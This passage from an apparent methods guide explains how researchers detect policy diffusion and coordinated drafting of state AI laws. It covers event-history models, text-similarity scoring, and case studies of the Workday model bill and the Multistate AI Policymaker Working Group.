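A curve adds all the governments together and so loses the most useful information, which is *which* governments acted once their neighbours, rivals or allies had done so. Event-history models keep it. They work as follows:

1. Make a table with one row for each government in each year, beginning when the policy first became a possibility.
2. Mark the row 1 if the government adopted the policy that year and 0 if it did not. Delete its rows after a 1, because it can no longer adopt for the first time.
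3. Add columns for the government's own circumstances, such as its wealth, its ruling party and the size of the local problem.
4. Add columns for what other governments had done before the year began, with one column for each suspected channel of influence.
5. Estimate how much each column changes the odds of a 1 while the others stay fixed.

If the columns from step 4 still help predict adoption when those from step 3 are included, other governments' choices add information about adoption that local circumstances don't provide.

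*The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion* (Shipan and Volden, 2008), the study of American smoking rules mentioned earlier, is a good example because it tested each mechanism separately and then all of them together. It covered the 675 largest cities from 1975 to 2000 and looked at rules on smoking in government buildings, smoking in restaurants, and young people's access to cigarettes. The last column of this table gives the coefficients of the combined model as changes in the odds.

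| Channel | Measure | Change in odds, tested alone | Change in odds, tested together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning | 10 points more of the state's population under other cities' rules | +49% | +38% |
| Competition | One standard deviation more people in nearby cities without the rule, relative to the city's own population | −33% | −26% |
| Emulation | The nearest bigger city has the rule | about three times the odds | +58% |
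| Coercion | State law forbids or limits local rules | −94% | −94% |

The drop in the third row shows that studies that test one channel at a time can overstate its effect. The coefficient for emulation fell by more than half once the model included adoption by other cities in the state. A city often adopted a rule after its bigger neighbour had done so, but by then many other cities usually had it too.

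A city that copies a prestigious neighbour should do so soon or not at all, but it can learn from a policy's results for years. Shipan and Volden tested this by replacing their measures with values from two years earlier. The coefficient for emulation fell by nearly half, while those for learning and competition fell by less than a quarter. A bigger neighbour's rule also had more effect on smaller cities, raising the odds of adoption by 59 per cent for a city of 50,000 people and by 34 per cent for a city of 500,000.

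The column for learning records how many people already lived under a rule. This shows that there was an opportunity to learn, but not that anyone studied the results. Shipan and Volden argue that the measure is a reasonable substitute because the rules later proved effective and cities seldom repealed them. AI laws have no such record yet, so the measure would be hard to justify for them.

The tetracycline problem also applies to this model. Its separate term for each year accounts for anything that affected all cities equally, such as a national report on passive smoking, but wouldn't account for a campaign that moved through the cities of one state. The model includes the proportions of each state's lobbyists who worked for the tobacco industry and for health organisations, but those figures are from 1994 and can't show where campaigners were in 1983.

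### Pairs of governments

Another version of the method uses one row of data for each *pair* of governments in each year. One member of the pair is a possible follower and the other a possible leader, and the outcome is whether the follower moved towards the leader's policy. The columns describe the pair (whether the two share a border or a ruling party, for example) and how well the leader's policy has worked. Volden introduced this approach to the study of state policy in 2006, in work on whether states emulate successful policies (Desmarais et al., 2014). The approach assumes that every state with the policy could influence every other state, so Oregon might follow New York as easily as it might follow neighbouring Washington.

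Comparing governments in pairs lets a researcher study whom they follow, but it also makes the evidence look larger than it is. Fifty states make 2,450 ordered pairs in a year, and if ten states already have a law, one new adoption counts as a move towards all ten, even though it was a single decision. This is Galton's problem, in which related cases are counted as independent, and a regression that does this will overstate the certainty of its results.

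DellaVigna and Kim (2025), in *Policy Diffusion and Polarization across U.S. States*, avoided much of this by keeping one row per state and summarising the earlier adopters in a score. They collected 602 state laws from the 1950s to 2020. For each state that had not yet adopted a law, they took the third of other states most similar to it in some respect, usually 15 states, and compared the number of adopters in that group with the number expected by chance. The score runs from −1 (surprisingly few) to +1 (surprisingly many). If 16 states have a law and 5 of them are among a state's nearest 15, its score for geography is 0.01, since about 5 would be expected by chance. If 10 of them are, the score is 0.998.

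From the 1950s to the 1990s, proximity was the best predictor of adoption. It has remained about as strong a predictor since 2000, but political alignment has become a stronger one. In the 2010s, moving from 0 to 1 on the score multiplied the odds of adoption by about 1.5 for geography, 1.6 for similar voting in presidential elections and 1.9 for control by the same party.

For two decades, state laws in general have tended to spread among states run by the same party, even when those states are far apart. So if six such states on opposite coasts pass similar AI laws in one year, the distance between them is little reason to suspect an organiser. A law that moved quickly through states of both parties would depart more from the recent pattern, and would give more reason to look for a shared scandal or an industry draft.

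DellaVigna and Kim note that neighbouring states may adopt the same policy because information spreads between them, because they have similar needs, or because of "a common shock (e.g., a shared lobbyist)". They don't claim that the earlier adoptions caused the later ones, and their model could not show whether a state adopted a policy because of a coordinator or a neighbour's example.

They do have causal evidence on a narrower point, that party control matters. When one party gained control of a state's governorship and both legislative chambers between 1990 and 2020, the state's chance of adopting a given law that leaned the party's way rose by about two percentage points relative to laws that leaned the other way. There was no such effect before 1990. However, a party can act on its own convictions, on another state's example or on instructions from a national organisation.

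### Independent learners and like-minded governments

Even in a model that includes every channel, governments that ignore one another may look as if they are influencing one another. In *A Formal Model of Learning and Policy Diffusion*, Volden, Ting and Carpenter (2008) modeled governments that know where each policy stands ideologically but not how well it will work. The governments choose a policy, see what happens, and choose again. In one version each government learns only from its own experience, and in the other it learns from everyone's. The two versions give such similar results that Volden and his colleagues think much of the accepted evidence for diffusion could have come from governments acting independently.

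Adam (2016), in *Simulating policy diffusion through learning*, simulated 49 states on a grid, all of which began with the worse of two policies. In some runs, states remembered only their own results, and in others they relied mainly on their neighbours'. Adam found that researchers who inferred diffusion from clusters of adopters risked finding it in runs where there was none. Reversals were a better sign of diffusion. When a government undoes its own policy without any change in who governs, as Bavaria's conservative coalition did with university tuition fees, news from elsewhere is a more plausible cause. Many datasets can't support that test. For instance, DellaVigna and Kim's main source does not record repeals because they are rare.

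Gilardi (2010) thought that Volden and colleagues were perhaps "excessively gloomy" about the evidence that governments learn from one another, but agreed that most studies can't show which mechanism is at work. The best reply to their objection is to test whether governments respond to how a policy turned out elsewhere, since a government learning only from its own experience would never do so. Gilardi later distinguished three kinds of success that could matter: whether the policy achieved its goals, whether officials could implement it, and whether it kept its political support. Suppose several states pass chatbot laws and a court strikes one down. If legislatures considering the same design then drop it, while those considering other designs continue, independent learning is a poor explanation.

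*Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies* (Shalizi and Thomas, 2010) illustrates a harder problem with a question parents ask: if your friend Joey jumped off a bridge, would you jump too? Ian might jump because Joey's example inspires him, because the two became friends through a shared love of thrills, or because both are standing on a bridge that is falling down. In all three cases, an observer would see Joey jump first and Ian jump second.

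Their proof depends on unrecorded traits. Joey's jump is evidence that he likes thrills. Since thrill-seekers befriend one another, it is also evidence that his friend Ian likes them, and so it predicts that Ian will jump, even if Joey has no effect on him. This link remains even if researchers observe earlier behaviour, add a third friend or assume that all the relationships between variables are linear. They can measure influence only if they can observe the traits that drive either the behaviour or the friendships.

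For governments, the equivalent of friendship might be membership of the same policy network. A legislator who already wants to regulate chatbots is more likely to join a working group on AI, so members' states will pass similar laws even if the meetings change no one's mind. Borders are a little different because states don't choose their neighbours for their views, but neighbours share newspapers, industries and weather. *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) treats such shared surroundings as a second source of false contagion, alongside the tendency of similar people to form ties.

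One response is to measure more of the hidden similarity between states. DellaVigna and Kim did this for 33 states, using surveys of voters' policy preferences and data on migration between states. The predictive power of geography and demography fell by over a third, which suggests that a good part of the "neighbour effect" came from neighbouring states having similar preferences. The effect of shared party control barely changed.

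Shalizi and Thomas describe another approach, which uses a comparison case that is equally similar but could not have had any influence. As an invented example, suppose a state's odds of adopting a law are 60 per cent higher when a fellow member of its working group has adopted it, and 40 per cent higher when an equally similar state outside the group has. Similarity would then account for most of the association, and the group could explain at most the remaining 14 per cent increase in odds (1.6 ÷ 1.4 ≈ 1.14). The method depends on the comparison states being equally similar and having had no influence.

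### What a dozen AI laws can support

Most groups of AI laws are too small for these models. Shipan and Volden's study had over 34,000 rows and roughly 500 adoptions. A common rule of thumb is to have about ten adoptions for each variable in an event-history model, so a dozen laws would support only one variable, and the model could not also control for wealth, party or the strength of the local tech industry.

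A Bass curve is no better, because nobody knows how many governments will eventually adopt. Twelve laws on a topic could be most of an eventual 14 or about a quarter of an eventual 50, and the same 12 dates would produce quite different values of *a* and *b* in the two cases.

A dozen laws can support a few simpler conclusions:

- **Unusual speed.** In DellaVigna and Kim's data for the 2010s, a state without a given law had about a 5 per cent chance of adopting it in a given year. That would mean about two new laws a year if 46 legislatures could act. Twelve in one year is far above that pace, so something drew many legislatures to the topic at once, although the count gives no hint of what it was.
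- **Impossible sources.** A legislature can't have copied a text that did not exist yet. The relevant date is when the earlier text became available, which may be months before it became law, so an investigator should compare the dates on which bills and amendments appeared as well as the dates of passage.
- **One strong pattern, chosen in advance.** Suppose 23 of 46 legislatures have members in a particular network, and 12 pass the law. If membership made no difference, 8 or more of the 12 would be network states about 16 per cent of the time, 9 or more about 5 per cent, and 10 or more about 0.8 per cent.

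So with a dozen laws, an investigator could detect a strong tie to the network but would probably miss a moderate one. Even if ten of the twelve had ties to the network, that wouldn't settle Shalizi and Thomas's question of whether the network persuaded those legislators or merely attracted them. To find out, the investigator would need to know what the network sent to whom, and whether members were already drafting their own bills when they joined.

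## Comparing the wording of laws

Researchers look for text reuse, meaning passages in one legal text that match passages in another closely enough to suggest copying. People who copy a law usually keep some of its wording. Two laws are enough for this comparison because each contains many sentences, whereas a dozen laws are too few for most statistical models of adoption.

### The procedure

1. Collect every version of each bill, with the date on which it became public. Include bills that failed, since drafters can copy those too.
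2. Split each version into sentences or clauses. A comparison of whole laws can miss one copied exemption among pages of original text.
3. Strip out boilerplate, the procedural wording that bills contain whatever their subject. Linder, Desmarais and colleagues (2018), in *Text as Policy*, give the example of New Jersey's enacting formula ("Be It Enacted by the Senate and General Assembly..."), which could produce a match of ten words or more with an unrelated bill from another state.
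4. Score the similarity of each pair of clauses from different governments.
5. Set a threshold for calling a pair a match. To do this, score some pairs that are known to be copied and some that are known to be unrelated, and find the score that best separates them.
6. Read the matches in the original text.

The unrelated pairs in the fifth step should cover the same subject as the laws under investigation. Two chatbot laws will both use words like "operator" and "minor" even if they were written independently. If the unrelated pairs were fishing laws, the threshold would be too low, and independent chatbot laws would look copied.

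The threshold also has to be strict because there are so many pairs. A set of 1,564 bills makes about 1.2 million pairs. If just one unrelated pair in 10,000 scores above the threshold by accident, there will be about 120 false matches.

### Scoring a pair of clauses

Here are two invented clauses, shortened to make the arithmetic easy:

- **State A:** operator shall remind each minor user every three hours
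- **State B:** operator must remind each minor every three hours

**Cosine similarity** compares how often each word occurs in the two texts and ignores the order of the words. If *Aᵢ* and *Bᵢ* are the counts of word *i* in each text, the score is

Σ*AᵢBᵢ* / (√Σ*Aᵢ*² × √Σ*Bᵢ*²)

Each word occurs only once in a clause, so the numerator is the number of shared words, 7. The first clause has nine words and the second has eight, so the score is 7/(√9 × √8), or 0.82. A score of 0 means the clauses have no words in common, and 1 means they have the same words in the same proportions. The score doesn't depend on word order, so "each minor user shall remind operator every three hours" scores 1 against State A's clause, although it puts the duty on the minor.

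**Local alignment** does take account of order. Linder and colleagues used the Smith–Waterman algorithm, which biologists developed to match genetic sequences. It looks for the two passages with the highest total score, where each matching word adds points and each mismatch or gap subtracts them. With their values of 3 for a match, −2 for a mismatch and −3 for a gap, the invented pair scores as follows:

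| Step | Points | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| "operator" matches | +3 | 3 |
| "shall" against "must" | −2 | 1 |
| "remind each minor" matches | +9 | 10 |
| "user" has no counterpart | −3 | 7 |
| "every three hours" matches | +9 | 16 |

A computer finds the best alignment by filling in a grid with one row for each word of the first text and one column for each word of the second. The entry for words *i* and *j* is the largest of four numbers:

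*M*(*i* − 1, *j* − 1) + *s*, *M*(*i* − 1, *j*) − 3, *M*(*i*, *j* − 1) − 3, and 0

*s* is 3 if the two words match and −2 if they don't. The zero lets a new alignment start anywhere, so the algorithm can find a copied paragraph inside two otherwise different laws. The scrambled clause had a perfect cosine similarity of 1, but it scores only 9 out of a possible 27 here.

**Fuzzy matching** counts the characters one would have to insert or delete to turn one text into the other. Changing "shall" to "must" takes seven edits, and removing "user" and a space takes five. The two clauses have 104 characters between them, so their similarity is 1 − 12/104, or 88 per cent. A "partial" version compares the shorter text with the best-fitting stretch of the longer one, which helps when a drafter has copied a sentence and added to the end.

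None of these scores measures legal effect. If State A's clause said "shall not remind", it would forbid the reminder, but compared with the original it would still score 0.95 on cosine similarity, 24 out of 27 on alignment and 96 per cent on fuzzy matching.

### What the scores detect

Linder and colleagues tested local alignment on about 500,000 bills from American state legislatures between 2008 and 2015. Aligning every possible pair would have taken too much computing, so they used a search engine to pick the 500 most similar candidates for each bill. They kept boilerplate in the text but lowered a match's score if its vocabulary was close to that of 1,000 other random matches. About 1.3 million of the roughly 225 million pairs had raw scores above 100, equivalent to 34 matching words in a row.

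They then checked the scores in three ways. The first used tables in which the National Conference of State Legislatures lists bills on the same policy. Among 1,000 bills from 34 tables, pairs that scored above 100 were very likely to come from the same table, but most pairs from the same table scored lower. On a summary measure that penalises both false matches and missed ones, alignment, the more elaborate method, scored 0.17, slightly better than cosine similarity at 0.15. Random guessing scored 0.06.

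The second check used pairs of states in which one had often followed the other in adopting policies over the previous 35 years. Their expected total alignment score was 46 per cent higher than that of other pairs. In the third check, pairs of bills whose sponsors had similar political views were more likely to have very high scores, although the typical pair's score hardly depended on ideology.

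A high score is therefore good evidence that two bills propose similar policies, though a low score is only weak evidence that their policies differ. These tests can't show whether a high score also indicates copying, because the tables group bills by subject and don't record which texts the drafters worked from.

Hansen, Jansa and Gray (2018) studied which legislatures copy most in *Copy and Paste Lawmaking*. They collected nearly 400 bills on 12 policies that spread between 1982 and 2014, and used cosine similarity to find each law's closest match among earlier adopters. Less professional legislatures, which have shorter sessions, smaller staffs and lower pay, copied more. On a similarity scale from 0 to 100, a law from New Hampshire, the least professional legislature, would score about 21 points higher than one from California, the most professional. Staff budgets looked like the main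 reason, but that result weakened in a second model with looser assumptions. Scores were also about nine points higher when an organisation had circulated a model bill on the policy.

The average score was 63, so a fairly high score is not unusual for laws on the same policy. Indiana's law on the safe surrender of newborn babies scored 71 against the Texas law of a year earlier, but it had a different age rule and added protection for the identity of the person leaving the child. Oklahoma's 2011 self-defence law scored 88 against Florida's, yet it extended legal protection to people who use deadly force at work.

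Given these results, a shortage of staff may be enough to explain why two legislatures pass nearly identical laws, even without a coordinated plan. The same match would be more unusual in California, where the legislature has a large staff.

Hansen and colleagues also found that states that adopted a policy later had higher scores, and took this as a sign that states settle on common wording over time. Part of the increase may come from how the score is calculated. The thirtieth state's law is compared with 29 earlier laws and the second state's with only one, and the highest of 29 scores will tend to be higher than a single score even without more copying.

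### How much AI bills copy

*Using AI to Make Sense of AI Policy* (Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues, 2025), from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and Brown University, is the largest published comparison of AI bills with model bills. It covers 1,804 bills introduced between January 2023 and mid-April 2025, of which 240 were federal and 1,564 came from the states and Washington, D.C. The researchers compared each bill with three model bills: one from the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, one reportedly developed by the software company Workday, and one from the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC). They ignored sentences of fewer than ten words, and counted a bill as highly similar if at least ten of the model's sentences scored 80 per cent or more on partial fuzzy matching.

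| Model bill | 2023 | 2024 | 2025, to mid-April | Where the matching bills appeared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyers' Committee | 4 | 3 | 5 | Congress 5; Illinois, Massachusetts and New York 2 each; Washington 1 |
| Workday | 3 | 5 | 1 | Illinois 3; California 2; New York, Oklahoma, Rhode Island and Washington 1 each |
| ALEC | 0 | 2 | 2 | Indiana, North Carolina, Texas and Utah 1 each |

That makes 25 matches at most, or 1.4 per cent of the bills. One was a federal bill, the AI Civil Rights Act of 2024, which followed the Lawyers' Committee's text almost sentence by sentence and in the same order, but left out the title on data security. The Committee also endorsed the bill. Pairs like this are useful for setting a threshold because their history is fairly clear.

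Wholesale adoption of these three texts was evidently rare, but the study could have missed much other copying. It counted matches only with the three models, so a clause that Oregon took from California would count only if one of the models also contained it. A bill with nine copied sentences would not count either, even though those sentences could contain the most important exemption in a law. For 245 long bills, the researchers kept only the opening and the passages around AI-related keywords, on average 23 per cent of the text.

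Journalists at *The Record* had identified six state bills that resembled Workday's model. Pham and colleagues confirmed most of these, but their threshold excluded Connecticut's SB 2 and included an Oklahoma bill that the journalists hadn't listed.

*Patterns of Textual Similarity in U.S. State AI Legislation*, an April 2026 conference paper, examined more than 600 state AI bills from 2017 to 2025. It found that copying between states was rare and mostly confined to definitions, while repetition within a state was common. Kim's 2025 dissertation, *Artificial Intelligence Policy under Uncertainty*, found much the same in a similarly sized collection from the same years. The two studies may well use the same bills, so they should probably not count as separate confirmations.

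Kim attributes much of the repetition to sponsors who reintroduce their bills in a later session or file duplicates in the same session. This is another reason to leave same-state pairs out of the count.

Copying is easier to find in AI rules that are not laws. In *U.S. State Guidance on AI in K-12 Education*, Memon, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) studied the guidance that 35 states and Puerto Rico have issued for schools. Seventy-eight per cent of the documents cited TeachAI, a non-profit, and some states reproduced its model guidance almost word for word. The topics states emphasised had no relationship to their demographics, budgets or politics. A common source explains this pattern better than similar local needs do, at least for the states that reproduced the text.

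### Which matches carry weight

A single odd phrase can be better evidence than a page of routine text. The strength of evidence depends on its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is under one explanation than under another.

Suppose that 60 per cent of independent drafters would use a standard definition of "artificial intelligence", and 90 per cent of those copying another state's bill would use it. The likelihood ratio is 90/60, or 1.5, so finding the definition in both bills is only slight evidence of copying. Now suppose both bills cite the same wrong federal statute. If one independent drafter in 1,000 would make that mistake and half of copyists would preserve it, the ratio is 500. These figures are invented, but the gap between the two ratios is realistic. The conference paper's finding about definitions is therefore weak evidence even of the little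 copying it reports.

**Shared errors** are the best evidence of copying because nobody has a reason to write them on purpose. Hansen and colleagues describe a Missouri bill that Governor Jay Nixon vetoed because it referred to the wrong federal statute, a mistake lawmakers had copied from an ALEC model bill. Some errors are weaker evidence because drafters can make them independently. If Congress has recently renumbered a statute, for example, many drafters may cite the old number.

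**Odd cross-references** can also be evidence of copying. A bill with no subsection (f) might refer to "the penalties in subsection (f)" because the drafter copied the reference but not the penalties.

Matching numbers are better evidence of a link between two laws when the numbers are arbitrary. A shared age limit of 18 is weak evidence because 18 is a standard legal boundary. A match on a 45-day deadline, a $7,500 fine and a threshold of 100,000 users in the same clause would be much stronger evidence.

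**Unusual exemptions** count for more the narrower they are, especially if the exempted product hardly exists in one of the states.

The order of items in a list can also help. There are 5,040 ways to arrange seven items, so two laws that list the same seven are unlikely to match in order by chance, unless the order is alphabetical or runs from most to least serious.

Automatic text cleaning can remove this evidence. Hansen and colleagues stripped numbers, symbols and punctuation from bills before comparing them, which is sensible for measuring overall similarity. But this would also delete the digits in a wrong citation, or in the 45 days and the $7,500, so an investigator has to look for them in the original text.

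Even a shared error shows only that two texts are related. The mistake in Missouri's bill would have looked the same if Missouri had copied the bill from another state that had used ALEC's text.

### Who copied from whom

The first step in finding the direction of copying is to establish when each passage became public, which may be months after the bill itself did. The earlier passage isn't necessarily the source, because both may come from an older text, or the later one may have circulated privately before it was published.

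Amendments can help show which bill drew on which. Suppose State A introduces a chatbot bill in January that requires a reminder every four hours, then shortens the interval to three hours in March. If State B's bill appears in April with A's wording and a four-hour interval, its drafter probably worked from the January version. If B's bill appeared in February with a three-hour interval, A may have taken its amendment from B.

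When a model bill also exists, the passages that a state changed are the useful ones to compare. Suppose State A adopted a model bill but rewrote four of its sentences. If State B's law contains three of the rewritten sentences, B probably used A's law. If it contains the model's original version of all four, B probably used the model directly.

The ACLU and Brown study shows how hard it is to tell which text came first without drafts. *The Record* made Workday's model bill public in March 2024, but three bills from 2023 already matched it. Pham and colleagues could not tell whether legislators had received the text privately or whether the model bill was based on theirs. The same problem arises with the Lawyers' Committee's model bill, which came out in December 2023 and matched four bills from that year. The study used only the latest version of each bill, so some of the matching wording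 could also have been added in later amendments.

Sometimes a government names its source. Memon and colleagues found that Wisconsin's school guidance presents some material as "borrowed from" Washington. They counted 61 citations of one state by another, mostly of a few early states such as Oregon and Washington. A citation like this shows which government borrowed from which for that passage, though other passages may have come from elsewhere.

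### Paraphrase and translation

A drafter can copy a clause and change nearly every word. "Providers must notify children at regular intervals" shares only the idea with State A's clause, so all three scores would be low. Embeddings can detect some of these cases. An embedding is a list of numbers that a language model assigns to a sentence. Sentences with similar meanings get similar lists, which can be compared using cosine similarity.

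Independent drafters who solve the same problem also write sentences with similar meanings, so a match is weaker evidence of copying when the method tolerates more rewording. Paraphrasing usually preserves the numbers, the exemptions and the order of the provisions, so these are better to check than overall meaning.

The same features survive translation. An investigator can also translate both laws into one language and score them as usual, but should set the threshold using pairs translated the same way, because translation software may give unrelated clauses the same stock phrases. Many studies leave out other languages. Pham and colleagues excluded Puerto Rico's bills, including more than 20 Spanish-language bills on AI, because their tools could handle only English.

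### When drafters use the same chatbot

Two drafters who have never met or seen each other's bills may now produce similar text because both asked a chatbot for help.

Legislators use chatbots. The Economist (2026) cites a survey by the National Conference of State Legislatures in which 44 per cent of state legislative staff had used AI in their work in 2025, up from 20 per cent in 2024. The survey covers all kinds of work, but many reports describe drafting in particular. KJZZ (2024), an Arizona radio station, reported that state lawmaker Alexander Kolodin had used AI to help write a bill on deepfakes that became law. News From The States lists drafting and refining bills among the uses of chatbots in South Dakota's 2026 session. In Kansas, lawmakers face no restrictions on using chatbots, according to KMUW's *Some Kansas lawmakers use AI chatbots in the Statehouse* (2026).

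Gizmodo quotes an anonymous congressional staff member who said that outside organisations were asking Claude or ChatGPT to write legislative language, and that the House's drafting lawyers spent longer fixing it than they would have spent writing it themselves. OECD's *AI-Generated Legislative Drafts Overwhelm US Congressional Lawyers* (2026) records the resulting errors as an AI incident. Drafters occasionally leave visible evidence that they used a chatbot. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), an aide to Representative Anna Paulina Luna pasted a chatbot's answer, including its time stamp, into the public record of a defence bill.

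None of these reports measures whether AI-assisted bills resemble one another. The nearest evidence comes from online petitions. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues, 2025) examines Change.org, which gave users in the United States, Britain and Canada an AI writing tool 11 weeks before users in Australia got it. Comparing how petitions changed in the two groups separated the tool's effect from other trends. Access to the tool raised the average similarity between petitions by 0.056 on a scale from −1 to 1, a 23 per cent increase from the earlier average of 0.240.

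The effect on bills could be smaller, because legislators choose among several chatbots and write their own prompts, whereas everyone on Change.org used the same model with the same hidden instructions. It could also be larger, because petitions cover all kinds of subjects, while two people who both ask for a chatbot safety bill begin with much more similar requests. The study measured similarity of meaning with embeddings, so it can't show how often a shared tool would produce the same sentence twice.

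Chatbots also weaken the test of shared errors. If a model tends to produce a particular false citation, two drafters could each receive it and not check it. An investigator can test for this by asking the chatbots that were available at the time to draft the clause, perhaps 100 times each, with web search turned off and no mention of either law. If 70 of the drafts contain the error, finding it in both laws is weak evidence that their drafters were in contact. If none of the drafts contain it, copying remains the better explanation.

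If a chatbot used for drafting bills repeatedly suggests a three-hour reminder, the suggestion may come from California's law in its training data. Drafters who accept it would then share California's text as a source, perhaps without knowing it, even though nobody had directed them to it.

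## Tracing shared drafters and model bills

Once matching passages show that two bills are related, an investigator still has to find out who wrote the passages and how they reached each legislature. They usually arrive by one of four routes, not all of which amount to coordination.

### How one text reaches several legislatures

An organisation can publish a model bill and invite legislators to introduce it. This route is the easiest to trace because the model has an author and a date. The organisation is coordinating the bills as an outside drafter if it recruits the sponsors, but its model is only a common source if legislators find the text on their own.

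A company or campaign group can instead send its draft to legislators privately. The public may then see only several similar bills, and the evidence of a shared drafter is in emails, file properties, hearing testimony and lobbying reports. If the drafter gets the text introduced in several legislatures, this is also coordination.

Legislators also compare drafts in interstate networks, whose membership lists, agendas and open letters record who took part. Members coordinated if they agreed to introduce the same provisions. If one member described a bill and another later wrote a similar one without such an agreement, that was policy diffusion, even though the idea spread at a meeting.

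Finally, legislative staff copy other states' laws. They may leave copied errors and stray cross-references in the bill, and a memo comparing those laws in its file. This is also diffusion, even if a lobbyist wrote the original, because nobody placed it in the second state. So a company that gives its draft to one legislator could end up with five similar laws after arranging only one.

### How common copied bills are

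The best yardstick is *Copy, Paste, Legislate* (2019), an investigation by USA Today, The Arizona Republic and the Center for Public Integrity. The two newspapers used software to compare nearly a million bills from 2010 to 2018 with model bills written by companies, trade associations and advocacy groups. They found more than 10,000 bills copied almost entirely from a model, and more than 2,100 of those became law. In a separate analysis, the Center for Public Integrity found tens of thousands of bills with identical phrases and traced the language in dozens of them to its origin.

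Comparing bills with known model bills misses any draft that nobody has published, such as one a company circulates in confidence. Comparing bills with each other can find a group of related bills whose common source is unknown, but someone then has to identify that source.

The newspapers' figures mean that about 1 per cent of bills were near-complete copies. Pham and colleagues compared AI bills with three model bills and found that at most 1.4 per cent matched. The rates aren't strictly comparable, since the newspapers searched for many more models but counted only much fuller copying. Still, copied AI bills are ordinary in state politics, so finding one isn't a sign that AI law is being made in an unusual way.

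### The Workday text

Workday sells software for managing staff, including AI tools that help employers screen job applicants. In March 2024, The Record's *How software giant Workday is driving state legislation to regulate AI* described a Workday draft bill, marked confidential, that some lawmakers and their aides had evidently been passing around. Central parts of the draft closely resembled bills in six states.

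| State | Introduced in 2024 | Evidence apart from the wording |
|---|---|---|
| New York | 8 January | None reported |
| Washington | 8 January | Sponsor said he worked with Workday and other technology companies, and spoke to a California legislator |
| Connecticut | 7 February | Sponsor said he considered Workday's ideas after its executives sent him the model |
| Rhode Island | 7 February | Workday said it did not lobby there on AI governance |
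| Illinois | 8 February | Workday said it did not lobby there on AI governance |
| California | 15 February | Sponsor's press release quoted a Workday executive, who was "pleased to have contributed to its development" |

The wording is much better evidence than the paired dates, because Washington's session opened on 8 January and Connecticut's on 7 February. With slight variations, all six bills limited their rules to tools designed or modified to be "the controlling factor in making a consequential decision". An employer could therefore argue that the law did not apply because a human recruiter had the last word.

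Critics disliked that clause most. Matt Scherer of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, called it a loophole that "swallows the entire law", because without independent audits no company would admit that its software was in control. Cody Venzke of the ACLU objected that workers could not sue.

Workday replied that the law should distinguish decisions controlled by AI from those made by an informed person who uses AI but remains accountable. It defended impact assessments, which companies carry out themselves, as a "tried and tested tool", and pointed out that California's bill gave oversight to the attorney general and the state's Civil Rights Department. It also said it had been helping to lay the groundwork for AI regulation since 2019.

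Workday campaigned openly. In October 2023, Chandler Morse, its vice president for corporate affairs, told Maryland legislators that the company was in active discussions in at least five state capitals, and urged states to harmonise their bills. Despite this outreach, no bill followed in Maryland.

The sponsors' accounts and the press release support coordination in Washington, Connecticut and California. They don't show that Workday wrote everything the bills had in common, especially as California's bill was a second attempt after a similar one failed in 2023. It is unclear whether the New York, Rhode Island and Illinois bills were coordinated. Workday may have supplied the text through someone else, or staff in Rhode Island and Illinois may have copied the New York or Washington bill, which had been public for a month. The company's denial that it lobbied in Rhode Island and Illinois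 is compatible with both explanations.

Pham and colleagues suggest that press coverage and organised opposition may partly explain why fewer bills resembled Workday's model in 2025, although their data for that year cover only the first few months.

### The multistate group and the Colorado AI Act

Workday presented its ideas at, among other places, a meeting of legislators from many states that Connecticut senator James Maroney convened in March 2024. The Future of Privacy Forum (2024), or FPF, a think tank that gets over 90 per cent of its funding from the private sector, organised what became the Multistate AI Policymaker Working Group. By October 2024 the group had more than 200 members from over 45 states. Any state legislator, official or staff member could join. Some sessions included outside experts, and others were open only to lawmakers and staff.

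The group described itself as a way for members to understand the technology and "to coordinate on related policy issues". Maroney chaired its bipartisan steering committee, whose other members included Robert Rodriguez of Colorado, Michelle Maldonado of Virginia and Giovanni Capriglione, a Texas Republican. In December 2024, 62 legislators from 32 states signed an open letter, IAPP's *Why now is the time to act on US state AI legislation* (2024), announcing that the group would release draft model legislation by early January. The letter added that a model written by some members did not imply endorsement by the rest.

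Three members of the committee sponsored closely related bills on AI used in "consequential decisions", such as hiring, lending and housing:

- **Colorado.** Rodriguez's bill, SB 24-205, became the Colorado AI Act on 17 May 2024. It required developers and users of "high-risk" systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, meaning unlawful unequal treatment produced by software.
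- **Connecticut.** Maroney's SB 2 failed in both 2024 and 2025. Connecticut did pass an AI law in 2026, and Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reported that its first duties began on 1 October.
- **Virginia.** Maldonado's HB 2094 passed the state senate by 21 votes to 19, and Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed it on 24 March 2025, according to CSIS's *After the Virginia AI Bill Was Vetoed*.

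The policy writer Dean Ball made the main accusation of coordination in February 2025, in the Hyperdimensional essay *The EU AI Act is Coming to America*. He listed ten states considering laws similar to Colorado's and argued that chance could not explain so many. He called FPF and its working group the proximate cause, saying that nearly every legislator on the steering committee had introduced such a bill, that the bills often used identical language, and that legislators had publicly thanked FPF's staff. But he conceded that it was impossible to say who had led the bills' creation.

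Ball's list allows a rough test of whether steering committee membership mattered. Counting Colorado, 11 states had such a law or proposal. Six were among the ten states represented on the committee, and five were among the other forty. If membership made no difference, an overlap of six or more would occur about 0.4 per cent of the time. The association is therefore unlikely to be chance, though the committee may have attracted legislators who already wanted to regulate AI.

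Ball's strongest textual evidence points to Europe. The EU's AI Act exempts a system from its high-risk rules if it is meant to perform "a narrow procedural task", improve the result of completed human work, detect patterns in past decisions, or do preparatory work. Virginia's bill had the same four exemptions in the same order and almost the same words. Colorado's act had only the first and third, so Virginia's drafter can't have worked from it alone and must have used the EU text or something derived from it. The shared wording doesn't show who brought the clause to Virginia.

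Jules Polonetsky, chief executive of the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), replied that lawmakers had set the agenda and that FPF had been a neutral facilitator. He said FPF had played no part in the Texas bill, which Capriglione had drafted with the Texas Public Policy Foundation, a conservative think tank. FPF's role sounds somewhat more active in its own review of state AI bills, where it wrote that it had "directly engaged with state policymakers on numerous proposals". That could mean anything from answering questions to suggesting text.

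FPF withdrew from the group in February 2025, saying it wanted to prevent misunderstandings about its wider work. Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy then took over as convener, according to AI CERTs, a training company.

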